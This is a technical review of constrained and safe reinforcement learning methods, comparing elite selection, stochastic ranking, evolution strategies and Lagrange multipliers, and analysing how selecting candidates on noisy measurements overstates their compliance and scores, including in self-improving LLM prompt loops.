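In *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wen and Topcu (2018) choose the feasible candidates with the highest rewards as elites if there are enough feasible candidates to fill all the elite places. Otherwise, they choose the candidates with the lowest costs, regardless of reward. The method keeps A and B if there are two elite places, and A, B and C if there are three.

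For a single constraint, these are always the elites that the feasibility-first rule would choose, because every feasible candidate has a lower constraint cost than every infeasible one. The methods can still differ in how they use the elites. Wen and Topcu weight each elite by its reward when they update the distribution, so the scale of the reward matters again, and rewards must be positive. With three elites, C gets 90/210 of the weight, or 43%, which is more than either feasible candidate gets.

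The version in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives all elites equal weight. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) drops unsafe candidates instead of using them to fill the remaining elite places, so only A and B would count. The paper argues that this matters most near danger, where most samples are unsafe. When a method only subtracts a penalty, unsafe candidates can make up most of the elites. The new mean then moves towards them, and the next generation contains even more unsafe candidates.

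Wen and Topcu tested their population method on a simulated robot that had to find a goal region and avoid a bad one, with four combinations of objective and constraint. Their method found feasible policies in all four. The projection method CPO needed many more samples or settled on an infeasible policy. CPO did worst when the constraint depended on the robot's whole history, such as reaching the goal without ever entering the bad region. In one test, both methods started with a feasible policy and soon left the feasible region, but the population method returned much faster.

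These were small problems, with 30-step episodes and networks of two 30-unit layers. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially for large systems, because it learns nothing about untested policies from those it has tested. They prove that, under certain conditions, the sampling distribution converges to an equilibrium. That equilibrium may be only a local optimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is feasible.

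### Getting across an infeasible gap

Suppose solutions between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4 are feasible, and the best one is in the second range. A population near 1 produces new candidates by adding random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under feasibility-first ranking, a candidate at 2 ranks below every feasible candidate, so it won't become a parent if there are enough feasible ones to choose from. The population can then cross the gap only in a single jump of four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. Stochastic ranking allows a candidate at 2 to become a parent if reward improves across the gap, and each of its offspring then has about a 2.3% chance of reaching the second range.

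Runarsson and Yao call such infeasible regions bridges. They ran 30 trials on each of 13 test problems, with 200 candidates per generation and the best 30 as parents. On one problem, whose feasible region consists of 729 separate spheres, stochastic ranking with P_f = 0.45 found the best solution in every trial. Feasibility-first ranking (P_f = 0) gave worse results on six of the 13 problems, including this one, and roughly the same results on the other seven, so the advantage of stochastic ranking depended on the problem.

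Small changes to P_f can affect how often the search finds a feasible solution. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the best solutions on most problems, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 trials then found a feasible solution. To check that the ranking was responsible for their good results, Runarsson and Yao ran the same search with a penalty weight that grew on a fixed schedule. This version did worse than stochastic ranking on most problems and sometimes found no feasible solution.

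The infeasible parents that make crossings possible also produce more infeasible offspring, so the search violates the constraints more often. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Feasibility-first ranking doesn't make the search safe either, because the method has to run D to measure its cost of 60.

Averaging the elites can also cause violations. If one feasible elite steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average may drive straight into it.

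### Constraints that conflict with the task

A population search can also fail to complete the task because no feasible solution does. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple navigation task in which the lane to the goal runs through a forbidden region, so the agent must either leave the lane or enter the region to reach the goal. The constrained cross-entropy method respected both limits in all 40 runs and never reached the goal, because an agent can respect both by standing still.

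TierCEM ranks the constraints by priority and filters the candidates through them one at a time. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining candidate, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least and ignores the constraints below it. With progress towards the goal as the top constraint, the agent reached the goal in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-ranked of the two spatial limits. A weighted sum with carefully chosen weights gave the same result. With equal weights, the agent also always reached the goal but broke the higher-ranked limit in 31 of the 40 runs.

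If both spatial limits are real requirements, only the runs that stood still honoured them. TierCEM did better at the task because its developers had decided in advance which limit to give up. In a harder block-pushing task, the constrained cross-entropy method did about as well as TierCEM when the goal was close enough to reach without breaking either limit, but it fell behind as Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the goal further away.

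### Elites or the whole population

Elite selection throws away most of what a generation reveals. Evolution strategies (ES), which researchers also use to fine-tune language models, can use all of it. They add random changes ε_i to the current parameters θ, give each changed copy a score f_i, and update

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ f_i ε_i,

where n is the number of copies, σ the size of the changes and α the learning rate. Low-scoring copies also affect the update. If their scores are negative, they push the parameters away from their own changes.

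Suppose the five candidates differ from the current model in a single parameter, by −1 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for C, 2 for D and −1.5 for E. With feasibility-first ranking and two elites, the new mean is the average of A and B, a change of −0.5. If the ranks are instead scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 from best to worst, the average of score times change is −0.7 before multiplying by the step size. D, which ranks last, contributes −0.8 to that average. If D's change had been 4, the average would be −1.5, while the elite average would still be −0.5.

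Averaging over all candidates therefore uses evidence about what to avoid and depends less on one or two lucky candidates. But the size of a violation still has no direct influence. D scores −2 because it ranks last, whether its cost is 60 or 600.

### Scheduling factory vehicles

In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues used this kind of update to train a scheduler for factory vehicles. The scheduler had to finish all deliveries as early as possible while keeping the average delay below 50, and it received feedback only after the last delivery. Each generation, they tested 256 modified copies of the policy, sorted them by stochastic ranking and used the ranks as scores. They compared copies only with others that had run the same training schedule, because results on different schedules aren't comparable.

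| Method | Met the delay limit, training schedules | Met the delay limit, test schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking with ES | 100% | 97% |
| Earliest deadline first (a fixed rule) | 86% | 73% |
| MAPPO (reinforcement learning) | 62% | 65% |
| RCPOM (Lagrange multiplier) | 60% | 63% |

The new method also had the best overall finishing times. Its adaptive choice of training schedules doesn't alone explain the result, since RCPOM met the limit less often when it used the same selection method. A more likely reason is that delays are measured only at the end, which makes it hard for gradient methods to trace them to particular decisions among many, while ES needs only the final totals.

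The 97% is weaker evidence of generalization than it looks, because the test schedules were slightly altered versions of the training ones. With larger changes to arrival times, the method met the limit 75% to 95% of the time. When the researchers left one schedule out of training entirely, the average delay on it was 54, over the limit.

The paper's theoretical analysis replaces stochastic ranking with a weighted sum: P_f times the reward minus (1 − P_f) times a smoothed penalty. At P_f = 0.45, the penalty's weight relative to the reward is about 1.2. The sum depends on the units of the reward and penalty, which ranking was meant to make irrelevant. The theorem bounds the error in estimating the gradient of this sum, but it doesn't show that the trained policy will meet its constraint limit.

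### A barrier with a convergence proof

In *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022) give every candidate that appears infeasible an infinitely bad score. C, D and E would therefore tie for last place, and the ranking would not reflect how large their violations are. Training has to start from a point that is feasible or very nearly so.

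The method combines the best candidates into a proposed step and tests the model that this step would produce. It accepts the step only if the new model appears feasible and improves the objective by a minimum amount that depends on the step size. If it accepts the step, it makes the next one larger. Otherwise, it keeps the current model and makes the next step smaller. Testing the new average before adopting it addresses the problem of the averaged elites.

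Because the measurements are noisy, the feasibility check lets the measured value exceed the limit by a small allowance proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that the measurement error is never larger than this allowance, so an accepted model can exceed the limit by at most twice the allowance. This excess shrinks to zero as the steps do. Under further assumptions, some of the models along the way converge to a feasible point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

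The assumption about measurement error is demanding because it must hold with probability one at every step, and an average over a finite number of random episodes can usually be wrong by more than any small allowance. The objective only has to be accurate with a high enough probability, but the number of episodes that guarantees this grows with the fourth power of 1/σ, where σ is now the step size, so halving the step size requires 16 times as many episodes.

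Diouane and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. It slightly exceeded the cost limits early in training but finished within them on every task. CPO did not keep its cost below the limits. RCPO and a version of PPO with Lagrange multipliers kept costs low but earned less reward on some tasks. The objective here also included a weighted cost term, so the barrier may not be the only reason for these results.

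### Combining ranking with gradients

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) uses a population of policies to help a gradient method explore. The policies gather experience, and a separate learner trains on it and regularly replaces the worst policy with a copy of its own. An earlier version of this design selected policies by reward alone. When Hu and colleagues added a cost penalty to the learner only, most of its experience still came from policies that ignored the constraint. Even with penalty weights of 1 to 100, violations sometimes rose during training.

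They therefore ranked the population by stochastic ranking and gave each policy its own Lagrange multiplier. They tested the method on five simulated robots that had to move well while keeping the average motor torque at or below 0.4. All the methods met the limit on one robot, and only theirs met it on two others. No method met it on the remaining two, although theirs came closest. When they removed either the ranking or the multipliers, the method did poorly on every robot except the one on which all the methods had met the limit. So changing the selection rule was not enough while the learner still maximized reward alone.

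Ranking can also influence gradient training without a population of different models. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) run a single policy 48 times. They adjust each run's GRPO score by subtracting a term that grows with the violation and adding a fixed bonus if the run is feasible. Their policy controls a hybrid vehicle for 3,605 steps, after which the battery charge must be within 0.002 of 0.55.

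They prove that feasible runs will score higher than infeasible ones on average if the weight on the violation exceeds

2 × (largest ordinary score) / (smallest violation),

where scores are absolute values and violations are in multiples of the 0.002 tolerance. A run that ends just outside the permitted range makes the denominator tiny, so the condition is hardest to meet near the constraint boundary. If the largest ordinary score is 2 and the smallest violation is 0.1, the weight must exceed 40. Rownak and colleagues capped it at 0.1, because larger values made training worse. They note that the condition is conservative, since the feasibility bonus and an ordinary Lagrange penalty also help to separate the runs.

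Over the last fifth of training, 75.4% of runs were feasible, compared with 27.4% for PPO with Lagrange multipliers, and the average return was within 3.7% of the best possible. None of the four training runs sustained the target of 99% feasibility. When Rownak and colleagues strengthened the preference for feasible runs by doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1, feasibility dominated the ordering within each batch and the policy collapsed.

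## Selection bias among the best-ranked candidates

A population search ranks candidates by measured costs, and the measurements come from a limited number of test episodes. Suppose the limit is a 5% violation rate and each candidate gets 50 episodes. Two violations give a measured rate of 4% and three give 6%, so a candidate passes with at most two. If its true rate is 8%, the chance of passing is

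0.92⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.08² × 0.92⁴⁸ ≈ 0.015 + 0.067 + 0.143 ≈ 0.23.

One such candidate fails the test with probability 0.774. If 20 of them are tested on separate episodes, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.774²⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one passes more than 99% of the time.

Now add 20 safer candidates with a true rate of 3%, each of which passes 81% of the time. On average, about 16 safe candidates and four or five risky ones pass. If the risky ones earn more reward, as a robot that cuts corners might, ranking the passing candidates by reward puts them first. The top candidate then violates the limit in more than 99% of generations, although most of the candidates that passed comply with it. The test results don't reveal the violation, because the risky candidates that pass have an average measured rate of 3.1%.

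Elite-selection bias is the tendency of candidates chosen on noisy measurements to be worse, or less compliant, than their measurements indicated. It can occur even when the test has no flaw that a candidate could systematically exploit. Each measurement is right on average, and the bias comes entirely from selecting the candidates that scored best.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing between projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint, even if each estimate is unbiased, because a lucky error makes an option more likely to win. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart and the best option no longer needs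 luck. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. (A simulation error had made the original article's figures fall too quickly.)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case in which true values and errors are both normally distributed. The best-measured of K candidates has an expected overstatement of

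κ_K · σ · (1 − r) + E[c], where σ = √(s² + e²) and r = s²/σ².

- s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, and e that of the errors specific to each candidate. Together they give σ, the spread of the measured values.
- κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The best-measured candidate is on average κ_K · σ better than the group's mean measurement.
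- r is the share of the variance that reflects real differences, so 1 − r is the share of the winner's apparent lead that is luck.
- c is an error common to all candidates, for instance because they all faced the same unusually easy episodes. Its average is zero on fresh episodes but may not be on reused ones.

When candidates are ranked by cost, the one with the lowest measured cost wins, and the formula gives the amount by which that measurement understates its true cost. Suppose 16 robots have true costs that average 30 with a standard deviation of 3, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is 25. Then σ is 5 and 1 − r is 0.64. The best-measured robot appears to cost 1.77 × 5 = 8.8 less than average, or about 21.2, but 64% of that difference is due to measurement error. Its true cost averages 26.8, which is over the limit. With four times as many episodes per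 robot, the error halves to 2 and the understatement falls from 5.7 to 2.0.

The formula covers a search that ranks by cost alone. A different calculation applies when candidates only have to pass a limit. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, point out that the test favours candidates whose cost was underestimated. A candidate that exceeds the limit passes only if its cost is underestimated by at least the excess. With normal errors, the average understatement among candidates that pass is 0.80e for those exactly at the limit and 1.53e for those that exceed it by e. It is almost zero for candidates far inside the limit, since they would have passed anyway. The bias is therefore largest at and beyond the limit, and the best feasible solution usually lies at the limit.

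### Optimized designs under a learned constraint

Engineering design provides direct evidence at a constraint boundary. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a design met a requirement, such as minimum water pressure at every junction of a pipe network. They added a safety margin that covered the prediction error for about 90% of random designs, then used an optimizer to find the cheapest design that the model accepted.

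Adding the margin barely reduced the share of chosen designs that broke the true constraint, which went from 49%, 37% and 51% on the three test problems to 49%, 35% and 49%. In a second experiment, the margin covered as few as 17% of the chosen designs. In almost every run, it covered a much larger share of random designs that were equally close to the boundary, so closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the low coverage. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

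These errors came from an imperfect model, not from a small sample as in the 50-episode example. Running the model again would give the same wrong answer, so only a check against the true constraint would reveal the errors.

### Prompts that improve themselves

Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions over 20 generations. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which it reused throughout, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions.

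The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each setting eight times. In this table, inflation is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
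|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant on every task except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. With 16 questions on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but there was no detectable improvement on the other tasks.

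Most rewrites were harmful, so an apparent improvement could easily be due to luck. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out questions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. Their formula, adjusted to account for the loop keeping only apparent improvements, was accurate on average for changes accepted in the first generation. With 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed value was 9.1. For individual settings, its predictions were off by several points in both directions.

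Two established prompt optimizers showed the same problem. GEPA evolves a prompt by having a model reflect on its failures, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of proposed prompts. Both return a prompt chosen by its score on a validation set. These are the apparent and held-out gains, with GEPA limited to 1,000 scored answers:

| Optimizer and task | Apparent gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Apparent gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
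|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

For GEPA, a larger validation set made the scores more accurate but did not improve the prompts, perhaps partly because it left less of the budget for search. In longer runs of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA accumulated 91 candidate prompts with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256. In these runs, the apparent gain on TREC with 16 questions was 26.5 points too high.

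None of these experiments had a constraint. Hu and Tang measured task scores, so applying their results to compliance is an inference. The arithmetic is the same for a violation rate, but the size of the bias depends on measurement noise and on how much the candidates really differ. Both could be quite different for safety tests.

Estimation errors can matter more for a constraint than for a task score, because a constraint requires the cost to be below a fixed number. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in a winner's estimated value from the loss caused by picking the wrong winner. In its simulations of randomized experiments, picking the highest average worked best for limiting that loss, even though it overstated the winner's value. A team can therefore be wrong about its model's task score and still have chosen sensibly. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement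 Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar contrast between reward and cost estimates. Reward estimates can be far off and still useful if they put actions in the right order, but even a small error in a cost estimate can put it on the wrong side of the limit.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a candidate, and Hu and Tang tried three rules for doing so in the main study. The first was a standard significance test. The second, the Bayes gate, used earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help and accepted a change only if its expected true effect was positive. The third chose a winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

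Being more cautious about accepting changes improved single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, keeping whatever scored better lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayes gate did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

Over whole runs, none of the other rules reliably beat the simple one. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically clear. In eight runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, the significance test accepted only two changes, compared with 22 for the simple rule, and missed 7.4 points of improvement.

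Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the questions may already make the simple rule harder to satisfy. An instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score. They call this lock-in. Changes accepted later in a run were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 implied by the formula for fresh questions, which is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it. In a small exploratory test, drawing new questions every generation doubled the number of accepted changes and reduced the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

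Lock-in could be worse for a constraint. A model that exceeds its limit can, by luck, be measured well within it. If the search never tests the model again, that one result can keep the model in place for the rest of the run.

### What the remedies cost

For the example with a 5% limit, these are the chances of passing under different tests:

| Test | One 8% candidate passes | At least one of 20 passes | One 3% candidate passes |
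|---|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes, at most 2 violations | 23% | 99% | 81% |
| The same test passed twice, on fresh episodes | 5% | 65% | 66% |
| 50 episodes, no violations | 1.5% | 27% | 22% |
| 500 episodes, at most 25 violations | 0.6% | 11% | 99% |

Re-evaluating the elites adds few tests because only candidates that passed need a second one. The second test removes most of the risky candidates, but if there are 20, at least one still passes about two-thirds of the time. The new measurements are unbiased until the search uses them to select candidates.

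A safety margin, such as requiring no violations, needs no extra episodes but rejects more candidates, here including 78% of those comfortably inside the limit. Thind and colleagues found a similar drawback when they widened their margin to cover 99% of random designs. With one type of model, the chosen designs finally met the coverage target, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse, and with the other type, coverage still fell short. Kim and Jang add that a margin of a set number of standard deviations doesn't correspond to any stated tolerance for violations.

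Confidence bounds can account for this selection bias, but they need more data. If a candidate has no violations in 50 episodes, the 95% upper bound on its true violation rate is 5.8%, so 50 episodes can't establish that the rate is below 5%. A single candidate chosen in advance would need 59 episodes without a violation. To cover whichever of 20 candidates the search picks, a team can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the requirement to 117 violation-free episodes each. For 200 candidates, it is 162 each. The requirement grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a model with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 31% chance of completing 117 episodes without a violation.

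Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that dividing the error like this works however the candidates' errors are related. Their own method gives narrower intervals when few candidates are close to the winner. It assumes that the winner has the best measured value of the quantity in question, so it suits a search that ranks by cost better than one that ranks passing candidates by reward. Bounds that assume little about the data can be very loose. In a trial with 349 participants and 17 candidate strategies, the tolerated violation rate was 20%, but Kim and Jang's bound guaranteed only that the rate would be at most about 30%.

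Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian adjustment that shrinks the winner's apparent lead without new tests. For the 16 robots, multiplying the lead of 8.8 by r = 0.36 raises the winner's estimated cost from 21.2 to 26.8, which shows that it probably violates the constraint. But the adjustment requires knowing r. When Hu and Tang estimated r from the loops' own records, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias with 16 questions, but the typical error in a single run was still 10.7 points.

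A fresh test of the final candidate alone is usually more efficient than a long test of every candidate. Giving all 20 risky candidates the 500-episode test takes 10,000 episodes, while testing only the winner takes 500 and lets an 8% candidate through only 0.6% of the time. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. This extra scoring removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

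The drawback of a final test is that it can reject a model but can't improve one, and in the example the winner nearly always deserves rejection. If the team then tests the runner-up, and then the next candidate, each test is another chance for a model to pass by luck.

Thind and colleagues therefore built one procedure that selects a margin and then certifies it on separate data. To keep the violation rate below 12%, they required at most 19 violations in 300 fresh cases, about 6%. The stricter limit allowed for chance and for the fact that they were certifying 40 margins. If no margin passes, the procedure returns nothing. Certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, 1,500 to choose the margin and 300 to test it. They later checked 22 of the certified margins on new cases, and the highest violation rate was 5%.

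Averaging over the whole population, as evolution strategies do, weakens the bias during the search. Suppose a candidate scores its reward if it passes and zero otherwise. A candidate with an 8% violation rate then gets 23% of its reward on average, and one with a 3% rate gets 81%, so the riskier candidate has the higher expected score only if its reward is more than 3.6 times as large. With elite selection from a big enough population, any reward advantage is enough for the riskier candidate to win. However, averaging also lets mediocre candidates influence the update, which can slow the search, and the averaged model still needs its own test.

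### Noise in multiplier methods

A Lagrange multiplier also depends on noisy costs, but the standard update doesn't choose among candidates. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes an algorithm that changes the multiplier in proportion to the current policy's estimated violation. A lucky batch of episodes makes the multiplier too low and an unlucky one makes it too high, but these errors cancel on average. If a policy's true violation rate is 5%, the estimate from a batch of 50 episodes has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 independent batches reduces the standard error to about 0.1 percentage points.

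The noise still does harm, because it makes the multiplier wander and can move it in the wrong direction for a while. The errors also don't cancel completely when the multiplier is near zero, because the cutoff discards some downward moves but no upward ones. This makes training slightly more cautious.

Selection bias returns if the policy learns from a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. Training the policy to choose actions with a low predicted cost tends to favour those whose cost the critic underestimates. If two actions have the same true cost and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower prediction is too low by 0.56 on average. Such predictions then serve as the critic's training targets for earlier states, so the error can build up.

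Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation of costs and poor compliance in a multiplier method that reuses experience from older policies. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in two methods that don't reuse experience this way, the trust-region method CPO and PID-controlled multipliers.

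As a remedy, Wu and colleagues train several critics and use their average prediction plus a multiple of their disagreement. This improved compliance but also ruled out some safe policies, which can reduce reward. Gao and colleagues instead add a cost to states that resemble unsafe ones the agent has visited.

Selection bias can also return after training. Because multiplier runs oscillate, a team may save policies during training and deploy the one with the highest reward among those that measured within the limit. If 20 of the saved policies have a true violation rate of 8% and each gets its own 50-episode test, the chance that at least one passes is again more than 99%.

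## Experiments that train the same task with different optimizers

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually wins. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight existing algorithms without proposing a new one. It tests them on industrial planning problems, such as choosing which power stations to run, when to service compressors and how much stock to order. The reward is usually profit or money saved, and the cost term adds up violations such as overfull tanks and unmet demand.

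### Eight algorithms on industrial planning problems

The cost limit was 25 in all 11 cases (nine problems, two of them in two versions). These counts use each trained policy's average cost over ten test episodes:

| Method | How it handles the limit | Cases within the limit | Cases where it earned the most of any compliant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | Projection | 6 | 0 |
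| CRPO | Lowers cost when over the limit, otherwise raises reward | 5 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier and projection | 5 | 0 |
| P3O | Exact penalty | 4 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 2 | 1 |
| SAC-PID | PID-controlled multiplier | 1 | 0 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 1 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in every case where any method did. Every method failed in the other four cases, although an ordinary optimization solver can solve these problems with all the constraints enforced. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures in three of the four cases to abrupt changes in feasibility, since a slightly different action can trigger a different production schedule and break a constraint.

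Three of the methods use an ordinary multiplier and differ mainly in their underlying algorithm. The TRPO version met the limit seven times, the SAC version twice and the DDPG version once. SAC and DDPG both reuse experience stored from older policies, and Ramanujam and colleagues suspect that this makes the algorithms' cost estimates less reliable. Using a PID-controlled multiplier instead of an ordinary one mattered less than the choice of algorithm. With SAC, it gave a lower final cost in five cases, a higher one in three and the same in three.

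Rankings by reward were less stable than rankings by compliance. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest operating expenses of the compliant methods when all the power stations shared one connection point, but its expenses were 76% higher than CRPO's when a network of four points connected the stations. In the stock-ordering problem, none of the eight methods violated the constraints, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. A textbook rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low earned a reward of 10,949, within 3% of the best possible.

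Ramanujam and colleagues also name a best performer for each problem, but the best performer may still violate the constraint. They rescale reward and cost to between 0 and 1, combine them with many different weights, and pick the method that does best for the largest share of weights. In one of the compressor problems, they picked the two SAC methods, whose cost of 11,461 was more than 450 times the limit. They acknowledge that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violations.

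During training, some methods reduced one kind of violation while increasing another. In a liquid-blending problem, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly stopped breaking the storage limits but increasingly broke a rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. In an air separation plant, shortages of product appeared only after about 150 rounds of training, once the better methods had learned not to overfill the tanks. Several other methods had almost no shortages, but only because they kept too much in stock.

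Costs during training also didn't reliably predict costs in testing. The two differed substantially for P3O and FOCOPS in both compressor problems. They also differed for SAC-Lagrangian in the energy storage problem, the only one where it ranked first. Most of these problems have no randomness, so the ten test episodes are nearly identical, and their small spread doesn't indicate how much a second training run would differ.

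### Correcting a late multiplier

A multiplier responds late because it has to build up. *CSPO* (short for constraint-sensitive policy optimization) adds a term that responds immediately. In place of λ, the model sees

λ + α·max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²,

where g is the excess over the limit, ∇g is its gradient and α is a number between 0 and 1. Taken alone, with a step size of 1, the extra term moves the model a fraction α of the way to the nearest point that satisfies the linearized constraint. The method is therefore a multiplier method with a partial projection added. The extra term is zero at every feasible point, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem.

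Dividing by ‖∇g‖² makes the correction stronger where the cost responds weakly to the parameters. In the toy problem with α = 0.85, the term adds 0.08 to the multiplier at x = 0.6, where the slope of sin x is 0.83. It adds 2.8 at x = 1.2, where the slope is 0.36 and the excess is larger. But the correction doesn't stabilize the toy problem. Near the solution, it adds friction of α on the infeasible side and none on the feasible side, and α would have to exceed 1.155 to stop the run from spiraling outward.

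*CSPO* compares its method with 11 others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. The first five tasks reward fast movement under a speed threshold, and the last four involve navigating around hazards. This table gives the return of six methods, with the cost in brackets, averaged over the last 100 of 500 training epochs. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region, IPO uses a log barrier, and EPO uses a penalty whose size a separate network adjusts.

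| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | C-TRPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,749 (15.3) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,597 (23.2) | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
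| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 68 (16.5) | 45 (25.6) | 42 (19.2) |
| CarButton | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.7 (34.8) | 1.1 (34.7) | 0.1 (24.2) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |

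CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, EPO on eight, C-TRPO on six, and PPO-Lagrangian and PID on five each. The log barrier, which in theory keeps every solution strictly feasible, met it on only one. Among the methods in the table that met the limit, CSPO had the highest return on every task except HalfCheetah, where it ranked fourth. Some of its leads are small, though. On Ant, its 95% confidence interval overlaps with PPO-Lagrangian's, and on Swimmer its interval is ±56 around a return of 91.

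CSPO also benefited more from tuning. It used α = 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation, while the other methods kept the same settings on all nine tasks. This matters most for PID control, which Spoor and colleagues found highly sensitive to its gains. Default gains could explain some of its very low returns in navigation. Setting α automatically from the size of the violation satisfied the constraints about as well as the chosen values did, but didn't consistently produce higher returns.

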